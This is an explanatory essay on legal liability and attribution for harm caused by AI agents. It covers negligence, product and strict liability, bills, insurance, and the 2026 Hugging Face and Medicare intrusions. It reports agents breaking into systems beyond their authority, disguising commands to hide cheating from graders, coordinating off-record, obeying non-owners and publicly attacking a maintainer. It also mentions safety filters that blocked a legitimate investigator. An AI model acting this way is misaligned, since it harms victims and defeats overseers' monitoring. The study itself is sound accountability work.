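Negligence is the ordinary basis for suing someone over an accident. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, lists four elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. A party should take a precaution if

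B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a lock that stops the agent from opening the breakers of medical sites costs the grid company €200,000 a year. Without the lock, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a power cut that does €20 million of harm. The expected loss is €400,000 a year, so the company is negligent if it does not fit the lock. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is €100,000, and under the formula the company need not fit the lock. If the clinic then loses power, the families bear the whole loss. They may reasonably ask why they should bear it when the company kept the money it saved.

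The formula also requires an estimate of P. A grid company has decades of records on how often a breaker fails, but none for a model released last spring. A court would ask what risk a reasonable company should have recognised, so the dispute about foreseeability would become a legal question. The families could probably win a claim based on the missing list of clinics, but people hurt after the false evacuation order would find it harder to win theirs.

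Causation is another obstacle. Even if the company carelessly left an old list in place, it can argue that the agent might have chosen the same district with a correct list. The developer can also argue that it owed no duty to patients of a clinic it had never heard of.

### Product liability and defects

Product liability concerns what people sold rather than how they behaved. A product can be defective because the maker built one unit wrongly, because the design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a bad choice by the model usually raises a question of design or warnings rather than a fault in one unit.

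Whether software counts as a product has been contested in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that lawmakers and courts developed product liability rules for tangible goods, with inconsistent results for software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product because the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

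Claimants like this route because they may be able to find the developer even when they cannot find the person who gave an instruction. In a later lawsuit, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at the request of its users. She did not name or identify those users, and sued only the company that created the tool, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

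Proving a design defect is harder. American claimants often have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, so courts compare costs and risks much as they do in negligence cases. Suppose the agent picks the wrong district once in 1,000 line failures. The families' expert might train a version that errs once in 2,000, but the developer could reply that the new version restores power more slowly. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would remove this burden for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The design of an agent that errs once in 1,000 failures would probably not meet that description.

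It can also be unclear who made the product, because the grid company wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the breakers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers expect their customers to connect models to tools, so under this rule the developer would remain the manufacturer in the grid case.

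### The new European rules

The European Union settled the question about software in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so an agent the grid company installed in spring 2026 would fall under the old 1985 directive.

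The new directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Several of its provisions matter for an agent whose workings the families cannot inspect:

- If the families present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
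- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the families have shown that it is likely.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from a failure to supply the updates needed for safety.
- A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes to an injured person.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, so the families could claim, but a shop that lost a day's sales could not. It also exempts manufacturers from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. A developer could use the defence for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. Foreseeability therefore matters even under a rule that does not require fault, but the test is what anyone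 could have discovered, not what this developer knew.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue operators by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. European law will therefore help the families if they sue the developer over a defect, but if they sue the grid company for running the agent carelessly, they will depend on their own country's ordinary rules.

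### Strict liability and what it leaves open

Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that courts make whoever carries them out pay for the harm, however careful they were. If a court treated the company's activity this way, the families would only have to show that the company carried it out and that it caused the deaths. The company could no longer defend itself by describing its tests and precautions, but it could still argue that the deaths had another cause, such as the clinic's failure to maintain its generator.

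No such rule covers AI agents in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would create one for American states by treating catastrophic harm from the most advanced models as the result of an "ultra-hazardous activity". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A rule limited to catastrophes would probably not help the families, because the loss of power at one clinic, though disastrous for its patients, is not a disaster for a whole state.

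The case for strict liability is that the company gains from using the agent and decides how much to use it, while the patients do neither. Strict liability treats accidents as a cost of the company's business, like fuel. Unlike a negligence rule, it also gives the company a reason to use the agent less when no available precaution makes the agent safe.

Strict liability can compensate the families without establishing whether anyone wronged them. In a negligence trial, a judge has to decide whether the company was careless, and the families hear the evidence. Under strict liability, the company can pay at once without explaining its conduct. Some families would prefer this to years in court, but others would feel that the company had bought their silence, especially if it admitted nothing.

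New Zealand handles the two questions separately. Since 1974, a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. Patients who want to know whether a doctor acted wrongly can complain to a separate body, the Health and Disability Commissioner. A similar arrangement for the grid would pay the families quickly and leave an independent investigator to establish what went wrong. This would work only if the investigator could compel both companies to hand over their records, since neither would face a lawsuit.

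### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind. The most serious offences require intention or knowledge, while others require recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. An AI agent can carry out the physical part of a crime without anyone having the required state of mind.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. After agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting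 that suit. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI, under consumer protection law, which does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in.

The gap widens when an agent pays people to act for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a broken substation quickly, and the agent might pay a courier to collect someone else's access card. The courier thinks the errand is legitimate, and the user never asked for a theft. When a person tricks a courier into stealing, the law treats the courier as an "innocent agent" and convicts the person who arranged it, but here the arranger is software, which has no legal capacity for guilt.

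Krook would fill this gap with new offences. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be a separate offence based on intent. This last offence is easy to defend because it punishes a deliberate choice. Strict criminal liability for a user or a courier is much harder to justify. Unlike a compensation order, which moves money to someone who needs it, a conviction condemns the person, and condemning a courier who had no reason to be suspicious would be unjust. A retribution gap creates a risk of scapegoating, and strict criminal liability would write that risk into law. The panellists in Keith's report also warned against automatically assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful.

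Companies are also hard to prosecute because a company has no mind of its own. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, British prosecutors charged the ferry's operator with manslaughter. The case collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that any one person senior enough to represent the company was guilty. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which allows a conviction if the way senior managers organised an activity was a substantial part of a gross failure of care that caused a death. The Act's test is a better model for the grid case than a search for intent. If the managers had seen the agent disconnect medical sites in tests and installed it anyway, a prosecutor could rely on that decision without proving that anyone wanted the clinic to lose power.

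### American bills

By mid-October 2026, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. State law and older federal laws therefore still decide most American cases. The table gives the status of the main measures, including European ones.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | What it changes |
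|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products new to the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes software a product and eases proof |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have eased proof that fault caused the harm |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate since September 2025, not passed | Would make AI systems products under federal law |
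| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026, not passed | Would extend hacking law to agents' operators and developers |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Would make it easier for third parties to sue developers |

Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was at fault. A defendant in California could therefore use Matthias's argument, which depends on unpredictability, to support a claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

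According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

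The developers' standard largely avoids the problem of intent, because a prosecutor could rely on what the company ought to have known. But that is close to negligence, and Murphy has spoken of prison for the heads of AI companies. When lawmakers punish carelessness with prison, it is usually gross carelessness that puts lives at risk. The operators' standard, as MeriTalk words it, requires the agent to act recklessly, but the law does not treat software as conscious of any risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a clearer version from Hawley, under which users are liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Neither version would cover the power cut at the clinic, because the grid agent had permission to open the breakers.

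The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) is more relevant to the patients. Representative Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft, according to the Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The patients are third parties because they have no contract with the developer.

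### Contracts that move the cost

Lawmakers are considering making developers pay for AI mistakes, but Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for them.

Such a term binds only the two companies. The families never signed it, so they can still sue the developer, which may then be able to recover the money from the grid company. This can be reasonable between two large firms, since the grid company decides which breakers the agent can reach and could ask for a lower price in return for taking the risk. A small clinic that buys an agent for its appointments has no bargaining power and no way to inspect the model. If the clinic goes bankrupt, the term will have protected the developer, but nobody will have been compensated.

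The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. It would also direct claims towards developers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* says that deployers could ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer is available and solvent, unless the deployers are independently liable for misusing or substantially modifying the system. This rule suits the case of the clinic with the appointment software, but it suits the grid case less well because a company that failed to supply a list of medical sites may have neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

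### When the responsible firm cannot pay

All these rules assume that defendants can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a firm develops an AI agent that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year would remove the risk.

The firm has assets of $1 billion and, because it can go bankrupt, cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore only 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million a year.

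| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss each year | $100 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net effect of taking the precaution | Gain of $95 million | Loss of $4 million |

A firm that cares only about its profits will not take the precaution, even under strict liability with no problems of proof. A negligence rule would not change this. A court would find the firm careless, since the precaution's $5 million cost is far below the $100 million in expected harm, but the firm would still have only $1 billion to pay with. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Victims would also recover about one cent for each dollar of harm.

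Compulsory insurance can give the firm a reason to take the precaution. If the law requires cover for the full $100 billion, an insurer will charge at least $100 million a year without the precaution and very little with it, so the firm will spend the $5 million. Less cover may be enough, because the precaution pays for itself once the insurance and the firm's own assets together exceed $5 billion (0.1 per cent of $5 billion is $5 million). However, the firm gains this extra reason to be careful only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and lowers the premium accordingly, rather than charging every AI company the same rate.

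Insurers would struggle to set that rate. Keith reports that experts worry AI develops too quickly for past losses to be a good guide, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A fire insurer can cover houses in different cities because a fire in one rarely spreads to another. If a hundred grids use the same model, one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once.

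The panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which addressed a similar difficulty in the nuclear industry, as a possible model for AI. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which raises the total to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any costs above it.

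In the example, such a scheme would pay victims $16 billion instead of $1 billion, but it would not persuade the firm to take the precaution. The firm would be liable only for its insured $500 million and its contribution of $166 million, and 0.1 per cent of that is less than $1 million a year. The other members of the pool would together have more to lose, so they would have a reason to demand inspections. American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. They also need a licence from a public regulator, which can require a precaution even if it is unprofitable. Without inspection by its members or a regulator, an AI pool would compensate victims better but do little to prevent the accident.

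Another approach charges firms before a catastrophe happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a minor accident. Punitive damages of $100 million per accident would add $5 million to the firm's expected yearly costs. Together with the $1 million it already faces, that makes the precaution worth buying, and the firm could afford to pay the damages. This approach works only if courts can recognise a near miss, and it has no effect on a flaw that causes no smaller accident before the catastrophe.

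### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the two factors they use are how much risk a system poses and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it.

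| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have altered |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would pay for harm done by agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls, with closer regulation for pit bulls. Society would mostly tolerate foxes, although someone who released a malicious model or was extremely careless could still be liable. Regulation would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests that high-risk agents carry digital "dog tags" showing their owner and permissions. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests corporate-style legal status, together with industry insurance pools or government compensation funds.

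The scheme is useful because it makes ownership as important as capability. The grid agent counts as a pit bull, so the grid company would be liable. The scheme is weaker on borderline cases. The magazine presents the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so they were closer to escaped dogs with an owner who could pay.

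English animal law also draws a distinction that the four categories leave out. The keeper of a tiger is liable for any harm it does, because tigers are a dangerous species. The keeper of a dog is, broadly speaking, strictly liable only if they knew that the dog was dangerous in some unusual way. An operator who has seen its agent ignore limits is like a keeper whose dog has already bitten someone. Unlike a dog's bad temper, though, a model's flaw is present in every copy, so one incident is a warning to every operator of that model. A dog also usually has one keeper, and nobody sues the breeder. With an AI agent, the developer's choices may matter more than the operator's, and the analogy does not show how to divide the cost between them.

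### Whether liability would slow useful development

Opponents argue that these laws would make AI companies too cautious. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and a related testing bill would divert time and money to "bubble-wrapping" products and set the United States back against its competitors. Several Republican senators made a similar point about China at the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents.

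Supporters of the AI LEAD Act reply that it leaves companies free to decide how to make their products safe. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, the Act prescribes no specific development steps and only makes unsafe products costly. On this view, the harm already has a cost, and liability only determines whether the company or the victim pays it. Development would slow only where it does more harm than good.

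That reply is sound if companies also receive the full benefit of what they do, but they often don't. The grid agent's quick cut spared millions a blackout, but the company could not charge them for it. If the company must pay for every harm but receives only a fraction of the benefit, it may go back to slower manual control, and the next line failure may leave far more clinics without power.

The objection has some historical support. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, although the vaccine saved many more people than it harmed. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The fund has largely replaced lawsuits against the manufacturers.

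A levy on electricity bills could compensate dialysis patients in the same way, spreading the cost among the people whose lights stayed on. But a vaccine reaches the public only after years of trials and a regulator's approval, whereas a grid company can install an agent in weeks. A flat levy would also cost a careless company no more than a careful one. To encourage safety, the fund would have to charge each company according to its safety record, or recover its payments from any company that an investigation found at fault.

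## Identifying the agent behind harm to other people's computer systems

In the invented grid case, everyone knows whose agent cut the power, but the victim of harm to a computer system often sees only requests from an address that may belong to someone else. Until somebody identifies the agent, its operator and what the operator had authorised, the victim has nobody to question or sue. Holding someone to account takes five steps: detecting the intrusion, attributing it to an operator, reconstructing its causes, notifying the people harmed, and making the operator answer before a forum. In 2026, investigators traced two intrusions to OpenAI's agents, one much faster than the other. A third case, in which an agent attacked a volunteer programmer, stalled at attribution.

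### How Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the agents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents first ran their own commands there on 11 July. By 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers.

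Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which language model was behind it. The company had already reported the attack to the police and other law enforcement agencies. It used AI to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It ran an open model on its own computers because the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked its requests. Hugging Face still could not identify who was responsible, even though it knew in detail what the intruder had done.

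OpenAI had the missing evidence. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which investigators did not at first connect to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

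A server name alone would have been weak proof, because intruders often route their traffic through other people's machines, which makes it easy to suspect the wrong party. These agents did so too, using a stranger's account and another customer's rented computer. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July to clarify that the maintainers of the test the agents were taking had played no part in OpenAI's use of it.

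OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

### Who examined OpenAI's account

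OpenAI first placed its review under its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A company committee is not an outside forum in Bovens's sense. OpenAI later brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

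Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They therefore did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. They could ask questions but could not impose consequences.

Painter later described to the Senate the agents' attempts to hide their cheating, some of which had worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but only someone with access to all the records can tell whether they do.

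OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the attack. It stopped the test, ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and reported the software flaws to the company that could fix them. These measures make a similar attack less likely, but they do not compensate Hugging Face for rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

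The Senate hearing on 30 September was public, but its witnesses were researchers and legal experts. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that one of them, Kokotajlo, asked Congress to make AI developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually let a judge demand such records.

### The Medicare portal

Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

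The Australian authorities learned of this much later, from OpenAI. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's reporting, dates the intrusion to 18 June and says the agent also accessed three other systems. OpenAI found out in August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, but the subject did not come up. On 10 September the company sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox that officials checked once a day. The email described the matter as a security vulnerability that OpenAI had identified while reviewing its models' activity.

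| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 July | 18 June |
| Operator connected it to its own agents | 20 July | Early August |
| Operator told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time taken to find out | 9 days | About 7 weeks |
| Time taken to tell | Same day | About 5 weeks |

The two delays have different remedies. Better monitoring would have shortened the first seven weeks, but not the following five, when OpenAI already knew. A legal duty to report would address that second delay. Someone also has to act on a notice once it is sent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra as well.

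### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI apologised in late September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The committee, made up of 12 members of parliament, questioned him in October.

TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC, summarises Kwon's answers. He said that the intrusion should not have happened and that OpenAI should have responded better. Nobody had contacted ministers directly, he said, because staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and had begun monitoring its tests in real time. According to Kwon, these changes allowed the company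 to tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

At the hearing, committee member Aaron Violi asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email to the Australian authorities. Kwon did not think so, but offered to check. A few days later, Guardian Australia reported that staff had used AI to draft parts of it, though people had reviewed the final text. The public would probably never have learned this without Violi's question, and it mattered because the email gave the authorities their first account of what had happened.

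The committee could not fine OpenAI, but the incident led to proposals for a stronger forum. In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a separate review, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour immediately. A new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027, so until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting.

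### An agent with no known operator

Both intrusions involved a large company that eventually recognised its own agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts, had no such company to deal with. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers.

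In the case Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the agent had accounts on several websites under a human-sounding identity, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its post. The agent published an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects. According to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Shambaugh did not learn the operator's name and had no way to check this explanation.

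Nguyen and colleagues use the case to test a broader claim that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes. From 15 papers and 27 interviews, they derived 20 questions for finding such conditions, such as whether an organisation has named someone to answer for harm. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. Some of the conditions are present in every current AI system, which makes that total less striking. For example, no AI agent is a legal person, so even a carefully supervised grid agent would meet that condition. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case.

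Nobody had registered the agent, and the licence for its software disclaimed all liability. A person could in principle have answered for the post, but there was no reliable link between that person and the agent. An institution could require such a link.

In an Undark article, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes that every agent acting in public have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised it and remains answerable even if it exceeds its permission. An "answerability chain" would connect each of the agent's actions to that person.

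### Identifiers and signed delegation

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests. It could show which agent sent a request and who operates that agent. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

But a label is easy to fake. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email and chat accounts. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and one case study showed that an outsider could pose as an agent's owner. The paper states that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority."

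A digital signature makes faking harder. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a code that anyone can check with the public key, but that nobody can produce without the secret one. Tobin South and colleagues applied this to agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), in which a user issues a signed record of what an agent may do on their behalf. For a researcher who sends an agent to collect public health statistics, the record might contain:

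- the agent's identifier and the company operating it;
- the researcher's name or a code that stands for it;
- the permission, such as reading published tables;
- an expiry date, and a place to check whether the researcher has cancelled the permission.

The statistics portal would check the signatures before answering and keep a copy, so its staff would know whom to contact if something went wrong. How broad such a permission should be is a separate question about delegation.

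Signed delegation is limited because an agent presents its credential only when it enters a system the normal way. The agent in the Medicare case got in through a flaw that required no account or password, so a signed record would not have stopped or identified it. Signed delegation works best for agents doing ordinary business, because it lets a service tell them apart from unknown visitors and treat those visitors with more caution.

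The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (December 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because existing login and logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action. They called for "responsibility anchors", meaning identity markers and auditable records that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. They also thought that investigators might have to rely on probabilities. A 70 per cent chance that an agent belonged to a certain company would justify asking the company for its logs, and might even support a claim for compensation, but it should not be enough to convict anyone.

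### Finding the cause with AUDITA

An activity log records what an agent did and when. If several agents contributed to a harm, investigators also need to know which actions made a difference and whether anyone has altered the log. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a method for both. It has five stages:

1. Each agent or person signs every message they send. The message also names the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is meant to have.
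2. A recorder seals batches of messages with a short code computed from their contents. The operator, insurer and regulator all hold the code, so nobody can change a message later without their copies failing to match.
3. After an incident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the harm.
4. It grades the remaining causes by asking what would have prevented the harm, and reruns the incident without each cause to check the answer.
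5. It reports its findings on each party under the four elements of negligence.

The grade for a cause is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the smallest number of actions that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, and |W| is the number of other events that the test has to hold fixed. If one command cut off the clinic and nothing else would have, the command scores 1. If two agents each sent a command that was sufficient by itself, both commands would have had to be different, so each scores 1/2. If one agent sent a bad command and a second failed to halt it as required, correcting either would have saved the clinic's supply, and each scores 1. The grades need not add up to 1, which fits Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not a pie to be divided.

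Du and Chen tested the method on groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. They planted some of the errors themselves. The table shows how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Remove one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Average each party's contribution over all combinations (Shapley values) | 0.223 |
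| AUDITA, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

A second test simulated robot accidents with structures taken from 42 public accident records. AUDITA made no errors. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". This is a good reason not to let a language model decide who caused an incident. Forged entries in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials, but had no effect when the log was signed.

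The perfect score mainly shows that AUDITA applies its theory of causation and duty correctly, because Du and Chen used the same theory to calculate the correct answers. Changing the list of duties while leaving the facts alone reversed the finding of fault in 69.8 per cent of cases, so a company that writes its own agents' duties could influence the verdict in advance. A reduced version of AUDITA, given ordinary logs that it could not rerun, identified the responsible agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the language-model judges. All the tests were simulations, and Du and Chen intend the result to inform courts and insurers, not to replace their judgement.

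### What identifiers and logs miss

AUDITA would have been poorly suited to assigning responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, but OpenAI's agents coordinated on an improvised message board. In a test where 31 per cent of coordination bypassed the record, AUDITA failed to account for 0.157 of the responsibility, though it assigned none to the wrong party. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and AUDITA's calculation time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. It takes one second for about eight possible causes, so 28 would take about 12 days.

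Signed delegation would not have made the agents' internal organisation much clearer. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent handed out about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and that other agents passed its assignments on. No person had authorised any of this. Since all the agents belonged to OpenAI, identifying the operator was enough to find a responsible company. If they had belonged to fifty operators, the investigation would have ended in a problem of many hands, where so many parties contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

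Self-hosted agents are harder to identify because someone who runs an open model on a home computer can leave out the identifier, edit the logs or keep none at all. Websites could turn away agents without credentials, but an agent that passes for a person, as the one in Shambaugh's case did, would still get through unless the site also checked people's identities. Rules that bind developers and hosting companies would cover many agents, but probably not the ones whose operators most want to hide.

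Even a cooperative operator may not have kept the necessary records. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR urged AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Without a penalty for missing logs, a careless company would be better off not having them. A law could add one, much as the new European product liability rules penalise a manufacturer that withholds evidence.

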